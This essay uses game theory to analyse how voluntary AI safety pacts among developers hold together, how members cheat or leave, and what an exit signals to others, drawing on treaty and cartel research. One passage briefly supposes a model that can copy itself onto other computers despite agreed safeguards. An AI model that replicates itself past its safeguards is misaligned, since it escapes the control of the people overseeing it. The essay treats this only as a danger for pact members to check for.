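A larger industry makes the shortfall worse. If sixty firms shared the danger, and each firm's restraint still gave every firm a benefit of 1, the stable pact would still have three members, although full restraint would bring each firm 57.5. Barrett similarly concluded that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would do without them.

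### What the others do after an exit

These results assume that the firms left in the pact do what is best for them. In *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, Chander and Tulkens asked instead whether any group of countries could gain by breaking away from an agreement that includes everyone. The answer depends on how the remaining countries respond. Chander and Tulkens assume that those countries stop cooperating and each acts in its own interest.

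If the six firms behaved like this, a lone leaver would receive 0 instead of 3.5. Even five firms that left together and kept restraining themselves would receive only 2.5 each. No firm could gain by leaving, so the pact of six would hold.

But the threat would hurt the firms that had to carry it out. After one departure, the remaining five would each receive 2.5 by continuing the pact and 0 by dissolving it. A company that expects them to notice this will leave anyway.

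Negotiators can try to make the collapse automatic. Legal scholar Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) notes that drafters can write a treaty so that it ends if withdrawals reduce its membership below a set number. But the five remaining firms could sign a new pact the next day, and each would gain 2.5 by doing so.

Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, assumed that coalitions care about the final outcome, not their immediate payoffs, to defend the prediction that the full agreement is stable. The six-firm example shows how such foresight could deter a firm from leaving. Once one firm has left, a second can raise its payoff from 2.5 to 4 by following, and then a third can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 3. The departures stop when three members remain. By then the first leaver's payoff has fallen from 5 to 3, below the 3.5 it had before leaving.

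A firm that cared only about the final outcome would therefore stay. But a firm that expected the others to take years to follow might leave to collect 5 in the meantime.

### Repeated dealings and late discovery

Companies in a pact usually deal with one another for years, so each has something to lose by cheating. How much a firm weighs that future loss depends on its discount factor, *d*, the weight it gives to next period's payoff compared with this period's. If *d* is 0.9, a million dollars next period is worth $900,000 now. A firm has a lower *d* if it is short of money or doubts that it will still be in business.

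Suppose that if any firm cheats, all six permanently stop restraining themselves. A firm that keeps its promise receives 3.5 in every period, which is worth 3.5/(1 − *d*) in total. A firm that cheats receives 5 once and then nothing. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as cheating if *d* is 0.3 or more. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, gave a general formula for this threshold, the one-period gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the per-period value of cooperation, which here is 1.5/(1.5 + 3.5) = 0.3.

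If the others take *L* periods to notice a cheat, the cheat receives 5 in each of them, and honesty is the better choice only if *d* to the power *L* is at least 0.3. With a delay of three periods, *d* must be at least about 0.67.

Now suppose cheating also wins the firm customers from its rivals, adding 0.5 to its payoff for each rival that holds back. A lone cheat then receives 7.5 in each period until the others respond. The threshold rises to 4/7.5, or about 0.53, even if they discover the cheating after one period.

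| Periods before the others respond | Lowest *d* without rivalry | Lowest *d* with rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A firm with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep its promise in the first column if the others discovered cheating within two periods, but would cheat if they needed three. With rivalry, it would keep its promise only if they discovered cheating within one period. Faster detection can therefore sustain a pact without harsher punishment.

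Rivalry also weakens the argument from foresight. When departures stop with three members left, the first leaver's payoff is now 4.5, because it gains 0.5 from each of the three firms still holding back. That is more than the 3.5 it had in the full pact, so looking ahead no longer gives it a reason to stay.

Leaving with notice is less tempting than cheating secretly because the leaver gets no head start. If it keeps restraining itself during the notice period and the others stop restraining themselves on the day it leaves, it receives 3.5 until that day and 0 afterwards, so it never receives the 5. But if the others continue without it, the leaver receives 5 for as long as they do, however much notice it gave.

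### Punishments that members would carry out

Permanent punishment has the same weakness as the threat to dissolve the pact, because once someone has cheated, all six firms would be better off forgiving the cheater and starting again. One of Barrett's two models avoids this by allowing only renegotiation-proof punishments, meaning those that the members would not all agree to drop after someone cheats.

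In the six-firm example, one possible punishment is for the cheat to restrain itself for one period while the other members do not. Each of the others would then receive 1. In a pact of three, they would prefer this to the 0.5 they would get from normal cooperation. In a pact of four, normal cooperation would give each of them 1.5, so they would resume it immediately instead of punishing the cheat. This punishment can therefore support a pact of no more than three members.

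A lighter punishment can sustain cooperation among all six firms. After a firm cheats, only two of the others take a break for one period, while the cheat and the remaining three hold back. The two on a break receive 4, more than the usual 3.5, so they would insist on the punishment. The cheat receives 1.5, which is 2 less than under normal cooperation. If *d* is at least 0.75, this loss is enough to deter it from gaining 1.5 a period earlier. The same condition gives it a reason to accept the punishment promptly, since by refusing it would gain 1.5 now but lose 2 in the next period. The lighter punishment is more believable than permanent collapse, but it works only among fairly patient firms.

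Members can also make staying more attractive. Helfer distinguishes treaties that can limit their benefits to members, such as those lowering tariffs, from treaties on public goods, such as the climate. A safety pact can offer some of both. If members shared test results only with each other, and the results were worth at least 1.5 to each member, then without rivalry a company would no longer gain by leaving the pact of six, even in a single period. With rivalry, the results would have to be worth at least 4. But companies may hesitate to withhold the results, because an outsider that doesn't know about a dangerous flaw can cause an accident that harms everyone.

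Penalties on outsiders have a similar problem. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, perhaps by restricting trade, but warned that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The United States, for example, passed laws allowing it to penalise countries that ignored international whaling limits, including countries that had left the whaling convention. According to studies Helfer cites, it had never imposed those sanctions, partly because they would have harmed American interests.

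### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

Political scientists often count both withdrawal and cheating as defection. Helfer objected that this hides important differences, because a state that withdraws under a treaty's own rules acts publicly and lawfully. The other members may suspend their own obligations in response to a serious breach, but not in response to a lawful withdrawal. A state that withdraws also gives up its seat at meetings and its say in later rules, which a state that cheats usually keeps.

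States also withdraw from treaties more often than people might expect. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. Most withdrawal clauses don't require a state to give reasons, although those in arms-control treaties often do. The most common type of clause requires advance notice. As Helfer pointed out in *Exiting Custom* (2010), a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect.

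Notice gives the other members time to respond, but it can't protect them if the leaver has already collected most of the benefits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members obtain civilian nuclear technology and then withdraw with ninety days' notice. A country could build facilities under the treaty and use them to make weapons after leaving. Similarly, an AI developer could use other members' safety research for years and resign just before it had to keep its own demanding promises.

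Longer commitments are one remedy. The model investment treaty that the United States adopted in 2004 prevents either country from ending the agreement for ten years and protects existing investments for another ten years after it ends. A safety pact could likewise require a member that leaves to keep the agreed safeguards on any model it developed with the pact's help.

Strict exit rules can discourage companies from joining. A right to leave works like insurance against a pact that turns out badly, so it may attract more members and persuade them to promise more. If leaving is too easy, however, members will hesitate to spend money on a pact that others may soon leave. Banning exit does not reliably keep members in either. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and returned within a few years.

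The main AI safety pledges apparently have no procedure for leaving, but a company can still give notice, keep its safeguards until the notice period ends and disclose any promises it has already broken. It would then give up most of the head start that makes secret cheating attractive.

### Punishing the innocent

The calculations above assume that the other members eventually know for certain who cheated. In practice, they may have only a leaked document or a strange test result, which can make an honest company look guilty.

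The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this problem in 1984 for a cartel whose members can see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price may mean that someone has sold too much, or only that demand is weak. If the members ignored low prices, they could all cheat freely, so whenever the price falls below a set level, they compete for a while and then go back to restraint. In the model, the threat of these price wars keeps every member from cheating, but weak demand still sets them off.

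Suppose *d* is 0.9 in the six-firm example without rivalry, and each period has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Without false alarms, the pact would be worth 3.5 a period to each firm. If the first alarm ended the pact forever, it would be worth the equivalent of only about 1.8 a period. If each alarm suspended restraint for just one period, the pact would be worth about 3.2. The shorter punishment would still deter cheating if real cheating set off the alarm 90 per cent of the time.

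Less reliable evidence requires longer punishments, so each false alarm does more harm. Better monitoring therefore catches cheats and also protects honest members. But political scientists George Downs and David Rocke, whose work Rosendorff and Milner discuss, found that uncertainty about domestic politics leads states to agree on shorter punishments, and so to cooperate less.

Safety pacts have another reason to avoid long suspensions. Customers get lower prices when a cartel stops restraining itself, but the public bears part of the risk when AI developers stop testing their models. Members could instead publish their evidence against a suspected cheat or stop sharing research with it, while keeping their own safeguards.

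### Escape clauses with a price

A company that values a pact may sometimes find its terms too burdensome. An escape clause lets it suspend a promise temporarily without leaving the pact. Rosendorff and Milner studied such clauses in trade agreements, where a surge of imports can put a government under intense pressure to protect an industry.

In their model, two governments agree in advance on a penalty for using the clause. Each then faces political pressure that it can't predict. A government keeps the rules unless it would gain more from breaking them than it would lose from the penalty. In that case, it can accept the penalty, break the rules for one period and then return to them. The other government tolerates this because it may need the clause itself later. But if the penalty is too high, a government under heavy pressure will abandon the agreement instead.

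The six-firm example shows why the price has to fall within a range. Suppose there is no rivalry, *d* is 0.5 and the others would punish cheating forever. Future cooperation is then worth 3.5 to a firm today. It would gain only 1.5 by cheating in an ordinary period, so it keeps its promise. But in a rare emergency, such as the imminent loss of its largest customer, it could gain 6 by releasing a model before the tests are finished, so without an escape clause it would break the pact.

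| Price of using the clause | Ordinary period | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm uses the clause, because it gains 1.5 | The firm uses the clause |
| 2.5 | The firm restrains itself | The firm pays, releases the model and then returns |
| 5 | The firm restrains itself | The firm breaks the pact, because future cooperation is worth only 3.5 |

The useful price range runs from 1.5 to about 3.5. The upper end is slightly lower in practice because the pact is worth less if other members sometimes use the clause. A less patient firm will accept only a lower price because it values future cooperation less. Rosendorff and Milner concluded that a cheap enough clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, but they count paying to break the rules as cooperation. If the price is so low that members use the clause all the time, the pact survives but doesn't provide much safety.

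The penalty need not be a fine. Under the trade rules that Rosendorff and Milner describe, a country that invokes the main safeguard clause must compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. Duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices cost less to impose, and countries had invoked the provision allowing them more than two thousand times since 1970. However, Rosendorff and Milner did not test their theory systematically, and countries' choices between the two provisions may also reflect how easy each complaint is to prove.

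A safety pact could require a company using the escape clause to pay for an independent test of the model or contribute to a shared laboratory. Someone would need to confirm the payment so that the other members could tell permitted use of the clause from cheating. Some AI developers' own policies let them relax safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones, but a company that pays nothing to use such a term has little reason to save it for emergencies.

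A price also helps when outsiders can't tell how serious an emergency is. Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (2004) considers governments that know their own political pressures better than their partners do. Similarly, only the company may know whether it is close to bankruptcy or merely wants to launch before a rival. If using the clause is free, the company can exaggerate the emergency. If it has to pay 2.5, it will use the clause only when going ahead is worth at least that much. But its willingness to pay doesn't show that the emergency is a good reason to expose other people to danger, because a very profitable launch may also be worth 2.5.

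### What the models leave out

The six firms are identical, but real companies differ in wealth, patience and the harm their models could do. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) describes a cartel in which the less patient firms begin with the largest market share and gradually give it up to the more patient ones. A safety pact might likewise give a financially weak company more time to meet the most expensive requirements, but that company could then leave just before those requirements took effect.

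The threat of repeated punishment works only if a developer cares whether its rivals cooperate later, and it might not if it could gain a lead they could never close. A single accident could also do more damage than years of retaliation could prevent. The six-firm example assumes that every firm's restraint adds the same benefit, but five careful companies may achieve very little if the sixth has the only model capable of causing a disaster.

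People also respond to more than payoffs. In an experiment that Helfer recounts, the political scientist John Orbell and his colleagues let players leave a prisoner's dilemma for a fixed payment. They expected cooperators to leave more often, because cooperators earned less by staying. Instead, defectors left more often, and the researchers suggested that concern for the group kept cooperators in the game. Executives who answer to shareholders may feel less of that loyalty, but the result is still a reason not to predict exits from money alone.

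Finally, the example assumes that every firm knows what restraint is worth. Suppose one company discovers that each firm's safeguards bring every firm a benefit of 0.4 rather than 1, because the tests miss the most dangerous behaviour. If all six restrained themselves, each would receive 2.4 in benefits and pay 2.5. Leaving would still save that company money, but the other five would do better to follow it or fix the tests than to punish it.

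## What an observer can infer from an exit

A company saves money by leaving a pact whether it has found a flaw in the pact or wants to exploit its rivals. The companies that stay therefore have to look at how it left and ask which motive would lead a company to leave that way.

### The company, the pact and the world

Sometimes observers mainly learn what the company wants. If a developer leaves an agreement not to sell untested models to armed forces and signs a contract with an air force a week later, it evidently values the contract more than the promise, but observers learn little about whether the agreement was any good.

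In other cases, observers learn about the pact itself. When Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, outsiders heard that one member had found the body ineffective. A pact may also be unfair, for instance if every member pays the same $20 million for audits, which Google could easily afford but a small developer might not. Or other members may already have broken the pact, for example by skipping their audits all year, so a company that leaves gains less from their restraint than the public thinks.

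The news may also concern the world outside the pact. A company might find that its next model can copy itself onto other computers despite the agreed safeguards, and refuse to keep endorsing them. It might discover that a safeguard everyone thought was cheap doubles the cost of running a model. Or its lawyers might warn that staying risks an antitrust suit, even if the company still considers the pact sound.

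Each kind of news calls for a different response. If the news is that a model can copy itself, for instance, the other members should check their own models at once, whatever they think of the company that left.

### Signals that cost something

Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, who all claim to be good workers. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that education can separate the able from the rest even if it doesn't make anyone more productive, as long as able people need less money, time or effort to get it.

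In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A given amount of education, *y*, costs the first group *y* and the second group half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If that amount is between 1 and 2, only the second group finds it worth acquiring, so the employer's guess about who is worth 2 is right.

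The same arithmetic applies to companies leaving a pact. A reformer leaves to get better protection, and an abandoner leaves to drop the restraint. Suppose the goodwill of customers and regulators is worth 2 to a company they take for a reformer and 1 to a company they take for an abandoner. Either can adopt its own replacement policy. A policy of strictness *s* costs the abandoner *s* but the reformer only *s*/2, because the reformer already planned to do much of the work.

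| Strictness of the replacement | Reformer's payoff if it adopts | Abandoner's payoff if it adopts | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Both |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | Only the reformer |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | Neither, since each gets 1 without it |

Economists call the middle row a separating outcome, because the two types act differently and observers can tell them apart. The other rows are pooling outcomes, in which both types act alike. Once observers notice that everyone adopts the weak policy in the first row, they will stop giving full credit for it.

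The size of a company's sacrifice matters less than whether an abandoner would find it harder to make than a reformer would. Bad publicity hurts both, and an abandoner that expects a huge profit from its next model may bear it more easily. An exit is hard to imitate when the company gives up what an abandoner would have left to get. For example, it might keep a finished model off the market, let outside inspectors enforce a stricter rule, or give its rivals safety research that it could have sold. By contrast, any company can resign with a statement of regret and promise a better policy next year.

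Signalling can also waste money. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that in the standard separating outcome, the better types pay for signals they wouldn't need if others could see their type directly. They pay just as much when the worse type is very rare, which Sobel considered unreasonable. If observers have good reason to think very few companies in an industry are abandoners, they may do better to give a leaver the benefit of the doubt than to demand expensive proof of sincerity.

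### Explanations and evidence

Most companies that leave a pact will explain why, which takes little effort. Economists call such statements cheap talk. If every company that leaves wants to avoid punishment, they will all claim to be reformers, so observers can ignore the claim.

Cheap talk can still be useful when the two sides want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed speaker and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. They found that the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and that the listener learns more when the two sides' interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but confirmed the theorem.

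Suppose a company leaves after finding a flaw in a shared test. It knows how much extra restraint would be best for the remaining members, who know only that the amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company benefits from their restraint, so it wants them to choose 0.1 more than is best for them. If they believed any exact figure it gave, it would exaggerate. Assume that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the amount chosen and the amount it wants. The company can then credibly tell them only whether the best amount is below or above 0.3. They respond by choosing the middle of the range it reports, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When the best amount is exactly 0.3, the company wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it gains nothing by lying.

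If the company wanted only 0.05 more than the others, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, but at 0.25 or more, the others couldn't rely on anything it said. The more a leaver profits from the remaining members' caution, therefore, the more they should discount its warnings.

Evidence that others can check is more useful. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she can't play better. When a company could prove its claim, its silence is suspicious. The company with the best evidence will publish it, then the company with the next best will do so to avoid being grouped with the rest, and eventually only those with nothing to show stay silent. This reasoning fails if a company has a good reason for secrecy, such as a flaw that attackers could exploit. It could then show the evidence privately to an evaluator whom the other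 members trust.

### A worked example

Observers usually have to weigh signs that point to one type without proving it. They can do this with Bayes' rule, starting with the odds that the company is a reformer rather than an abandoner and multiplying them by how many times more likely a reformer is than an abandoner to do what the company did. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, since nobody has records of enough exits from AI pacts to estimate them.

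| What the company does | Probability for a reformer | Probability for an abandoner | Chance it is a reformer, from even odds | The same, if only one in five is a reformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves and adopts a stricter public replacement | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 60% |
| Leaves quietly when the rule first binds | 0.05 | 0.40 | 11% | 3% |
| Leaves after a political shock that drives most members out | 0.50 | 0.60 | 45% | 17% |

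To illustrate the fourth column, suppose 100 reformers and 100 abandoners leave. Of these, 30 reformers and 5 abandoners adopt a stricter replacement, so 30 of those 35 companies, or 86 per cent, are reformers. Only 5 of the 45 that leave quietly when the rule first binds are reformers. The last row starts with 100 members of each type, of which 50 reformers and 60 abandoners leave. Because the shock drives out similar numbers of both types, an exit hardly changes the odds that a company is a reformer.

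A company's next steps can still distinguish reformers from abandoners. If 30 per cent of the 50 reformers and 5 per cent of the 60 abandoners adopt a stricter replacement, 15 reformers and 3 abandoners do so, and a company that adopts one has an 83 per cent probability of being a reformer. This assumes that the shock doesn't affect who writes a replacement. In practice, a reformer under political attack may keep its policy private, which makes the lack of a public policy weaker evidence that a company is an abandoner.

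The final column shows how much the inference depends on the starting odds. Someone who thinks abandoners are common should still doubt a company that adopts a stricter policy. Such a policy also becomes weaker evidence as abandoners learn to copy it. If 20 per cent of them adopted one instead of 5 per cent, the 86 per cent figure would fall to 60.

### Why later exits reveal less

When companies leave a pact one after another, each exit may not be independent evidence against it, because the later companies have seen the earlier ones go. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has some private information and sees what the earlier people did, but not what they knew. An informational cascade starts when it becomes rational for a person to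 copy the others regardless of their own information.

Suppose a pact is equally likely to be sound or worthless, and each member's private assessment is right 70 per cent of the time. The first company leaves because it thinks the pact is worthless. The second leaves if it agrees. If it disagrees, the two assessments cancel out and it chooses at random. After two exits, the third company leaves even if it thinks the pact is sound, because the two exits outweigh its own assessment. The fourth knows this, so it learns nothing from the third exit and leaves for the same reason.

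| Companies that have left | Chance the pact is worthless, judging by the exits | The same, if each had published a negative assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 75% | 93% |
| 6 | 75% | 99% |

After two exits, the remaining companies follow the earlier ones instead of relying on their own assessments, so six exits are no stronger evidence than two that the pact is flawed. About a quarter of the pacts that break up this way are sound. The collapse is easy to interrupt. If an outside evaluator no more accurate than a single member reports after the second exit that the pact works, the third company will go back to relying on its own assessment.

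A well-informed company can start a cascade alone. If it leaves first and the others believe its judgement is even slightly better than theirs, they will all follow, and the whole industry will act on one company's assessment. Courts have tried to avoid this problem. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from most junior to most senior. The smallest members of a pact could similarly give their assessments before the largest one does.

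In this model, one company's exit doesn't change what the pact is worth to the others. In the earlier example of six firms, it does, because once only three members remain, another exit makes restraint unprofitable for the last two. A company may also leave because each departure makes the remaining members easier political targets, which may be one reason large American banks left a climate alliance within weeks of one another. Observers can learn even less about the pact from late exits made for such reasons. But a late leaver that publishes new test results does give them new information, and a company that stays when everyone else leaves may know something the others don't.

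Companies can also join in waves. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday in September. Once three had done so, silence from the fourth would have been conspicuous, so observers could infer less about its views than about the first lab's.

### Signs of a reformer, and how to fake them

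Timing is often the easiest sign to check. A rule barely constrains a company until it first prevents something the company wants to do, such as releasing a finished model. A company that leaves long before then gains no immediate sales. Leaving just as the rule starts to constrain the company looks worse, but it isn't conclusive. Reformers may leave then too, because some faults in a rule appear only when somebody applies it. An abandoner that plans ahead can also leave a year early, while outsiders still don't know what it is training. Observers should therefore recheck the date once they learn when work on the model began. The same check applies when a company rewrites its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

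A company that gives notice before leaving a commitment gets no head start if it keeps the commitment during the notice period. But a company can give six months' notice when its model needs seven more months of work anyway, so the notice doesn't delay the release. Notice is more convincing when the model is ready and the company holds it back until the period ends.

A departing member's reasons are stronger evidence when others can test them. Other members can check a claim that a particular test missed a particular ability in three models, but nobody can disprove a statement that the rules "no longer reflect reality". A reformer is likely to have such evidence because the evidence changed its mind. It may also have complained before leaving, and its complaints may be in the minutes. Old minutes that other members also hold are close to what Spence called an index, which an applicant can't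 alter, unlike a signal. An abandoner can still decide to leave and then search for a flaw, and it will probably find one because few pacts are perfect. Observers then have to judge whether the flaw is serious enough to explain the exit.

If a company says what would bring it back, the other companies can test its sincerity by meeting that condition. This is risky for a company that doesn't intend to return, because the others might meet the condition and leave it without an excuse. Such a company will prefer a condition that nobody can meet, such as the participation of every developer in the world, or one so vague that it can always claim to be dissatisfied. A useful condition specifies what must change, who must change it and how everyone will know that they have.

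An observer judging a replacement policy should look less at the number of promises than at whether it covers the same models, who enforces it, and whether the company can change it alone. A company abandoning its commitments can write strict rules about things it never planned to do while relaxing the one rule that delays its next product. According to Helfer, international law has a presumption against this kind of partial exit, so a state generally can't drop only the treaty clause it dislikes. A company writing its own replacement can leave out such a clause. It can also set a start date two years away and revise the policy before it takes effect.

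Costs come in several forms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four of them in a 2023 brief on signalling in AI:

- a company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break;
- it can sink money into something like a testing facility at the start;
- it can accept a cost that it pays in instalments, such as continuing inspections;
- it can pay a cost up front that it may later recover, for example by making its models easier to interpret.

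A new public promise from a company that has just broken one is weak evidence that it still takes safety seriously. Agreeing to inspections is better evidence, because a company that had abandoned safety would have to keep paying for them after the publicity faded. Such a company can fake a sacrifice by announcing spending it had already budgeted, or by delaying a model that wasn't ready and calling the delay restraint.

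The political scientist Averell Schmidt examined treaties registered with the United Nations and found that a state's withdrawal damaged its relations with the treaty's other members, who then ratified fewer agreements with it. If companies react similarly, a company that leaves a safety commitment will lose some cooperation from the other members. But this may happen to reformers and abandoners alike, in which case the loss doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

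A company's conduct after it leaves is the most reliable sign of whether it is a reformer or an abandoner, but it is also the last to appear. A reformer would be expected to keep the safeguards it said were worth having, help repair the test it criticised, and return if the others meet its conditions. An abandoner can behave well until attention moves on, so a company's conduct is most informative the next time restraint would put it at a serious disadvantage. An abandoner that keeps the safeguards for years just to protect its reputation still gives the public most of the protection a reformer would.

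### Mixed motives and effects

These labels are crude, since hardly any company is probably purely one type or the other. Its researchers may want better tests while its sales staff want an earlier launch, and the board may approve the exit for both reasons. A more practical question for the other members is whether the company would come back if they fixed the flaw. That question may have a yes-or-no answer even if nobody on the board could say which motive was stronger.

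When a company leaves a pact, the other members usually have to respond before they know what it will do with its freedom. They care about its motives because a company that wants to reform the commitments will probably act differently from one that is abandoning them. The objection that only effects matter is right when the effects are already clear. If a company leaves and releases a model that can break into hospital networks, the hospitals need protection whatever its reasons were, and regulators shouldn't wait to learn them.

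How sure observers need to be before punishing a company depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly punishing a reformer does 1 unit of harm, and letting an abandoner go unpunished does 2. Observers should then punish whenever the chance that the company is an abandoner exceeds one third. In the case of the political shock, that chance is 55 per cent, so they should punish. If the two harms were swapped, the threshold would be two thirds, and they should leave the company alone.

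A company's motive for leaving matters least when it brings evidence that others can check. If a company that abandoned its commitments shows that a test misses a dangerous ability, the test is faulty whatever the company's motive, and the remaining members should repair it even if they also decide to punish the company.

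## Threatening to leave as a way to change the terms

A company's threat to leave a pact comes while the other members can still change the terms, which is usually their best chance to keep the company. In the exit and voice game, the threat works if the company would really leave and the others would rather give way than lose it. In practice, the others must also be able to meet the company's demand without driving out members who want the opposite.

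### When a threat should work

The United States met these conditions in 2018, when it threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates international mail. It objected to the fees that postal services pay each other to deliver letters and small parcels from abroad. China paid low rates as a developing country, so a seller in Shenzhen could sometimes send a parcel to New York for less than a seller in New Jersey could.

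The United States had an alternative, because it could set its own rates and make separate deals with other postal services. The other members needed access to its huge market. They could also grant the demand by changing a schedule of fees, and several other countries that received more parcels than they sent had similar complaints. China stood to lose, but it could hardly threaten to leave a system that delivered its exporters' parcels. In September 2019, about three weeks before the American withdrawal would have taken effect, the members agreed to let the largest importers set their own rates from the following July, and the United States stayed.

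Opposite demands are harder to handle when both sides can leave. Suppose a safety pact among six AI developers requires 60 days of outside testing before a release. One member will stay only if the period falls to 30 days or less. Another would leave if the period were shortened at all, because it considers anything under 60 days worthless. The other four would accept either. No testing period keeps all six, so the four must decide which of the two members they need more. If the second member had instead wanted more independent testers, the four could have satisfied both.

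A concession can also encourage members who had no intention of leaving to make demands of their own. Suppose losing a member would do 2 units of harm to the others, and granting it a special exemption to keep it would do 1. They should grant the exemption if nobody else will ask for one. If three more members then demand and receive the same exemption, the total harm is 4 units, and the others would have done better to let the first member go.

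Sometimes a member objects to belonging to the pact at all. If its lawyers think any agreement with competitors invites a lawsuit, a shorter testing period will not reassure them. Even if the other members would concede almost anything to keep the company, they may have nothing to offer that would solve its problem.

### The record of international organisations

Political scientists have studied withdrawals by states more systematically than withdrawals by companies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) describe the largest collection of cases in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a summary of their research for the United Nations University. They searched news reports, archives and other sources for exits from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, and found 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions by other members. That is three or four withdrawals a year worldwide,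 and the rate has not risen in recent years.

States threaten to leave much more often than they leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, about 90 per cent of threats are never carried out. Vabulas put the figure at 80 per cent in an interview with Khan (2025). The political scientist Robert Keohane wrote in his review of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), that states carry out fewer than 10 per cent of their threats.

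The share of threats that states carry out probably depends on what counts as a threat. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits since 1945 in regional organisations such as the European Union. States carried out roughly two in five of these threats if every exit followed one, and fewer if some states left without warning.

None of these figures shows how often such threats succeed. Vabulas told Khan that states back down after a change of heart, a change of government or some progress in their talks, and only progress in talks suggests that the threat worked. Several African governments threatened to leave the International Criminal Court and then stayed, some after domestic courts or new governments intervened. Kenya stayed but remained hostile, so a member that backs down may still be dissatisfied.

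Attributing a concession to a threat is also difficult. President Trump threatened in 2018 to take the United States out of NATO, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that other members then sped up their plans to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence. But those members had already agreed to that target in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, and both the agreement and the annexation gave them reason to spend more whatever Trump said. The postal case is clearer because the members changed a specific rule shortly before a deadline that the threat had created.

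States that actually leave are often bargaining for change. In an article for the politics site Good Authority, the two researchers report that two thirds of withdrawals had this aim, and that half of the states that withdrew later returned. They add that exit alone rarely brings deep change. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, in the 1980s and returned about two decades later, in 2003, after the agency had cut its budget and changed how it hired staff. But the US government had another reason to return, since by then it wanted international support for the war in Iraq.

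States are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have diverged from those of the other members, or when they are losing power. A declining state has reason to press its demands while it still has influence, whereas a rising one can wait. Divergent preferences make a threat to leave more believable, because the state gains less by staying, but they also make its demands harder for the other members to accept.

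A chapter of *Exit from International Organizations* links withdrawal to worse perceptions of a country's political risk and a lower chance of election to the UN Security Council. The material losses from leaving economic organisations were small on average. A state that repeatedly threatens to leave without doing so also loses credibility.

International organisations usually survive when members leave. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, with an extension to 2020, and compared how long they lasted with and without withdrawals. On average, withdrawals did not raise the risk that an organisation would die, although the departure of founding members did. The researchers were surprised to find that the departure of economically powerful members was associated with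 better survival. Their case studies suggest that the remaining members either reformed the organisation or became more united once a powerful dissenter had left. In exploratory case studies by Panke and colleagues, regional organisations also often responded to threats and exits by strengthening their institutions.

### Where companies differ from states

The organisations in these studies have a founding treaty, at least three member states and an independent secretariat. Good Authority lists what this definition excludes, including informal groups such as the G7 and agreements without a permanent headquarters. Most company pledges are more like these excluded arrangements. Even for states, then, the main dataset does not cover the kind of arrangement most similar to the White House Accord.

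Most international organisations require notice of six months to a year, which allows time for bargaining after a member announces that it will leave. The postal agreement came at the end of such a period. A bank or an AI developer can often leave a pledge on the day it announces the decision, so the other members may learn of the threat and the exit at the same time. A state's withdrawal may also need legislation, and its diplomats and civil servants often have reasons to resist it, while a chief executive can face much less resistance.

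A member that leaves an international organisation loses its votes, staff posts and say over budgets. A climate or safety pledge may offer its members little beyond a good reputation, and if customers or politicians start to dislike the pledge, membership can hurt that reputation instead. Companies also compete with one another and, unlike states, are subject to antitrust law. Fishing companies that agreed among themselves to limit fishing, as governments can, might end up in court.

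Finally, states return because they and most of the organisations they left still exist. A company pact that loses its main members can close within months, leaving nothing to rejoin.

### The rise and end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with support from the United Nations. Its members promised to bring emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. Net zero means that removals of carbon from the air balance any remaining emissions. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 banks with more than 40 per cent of global banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

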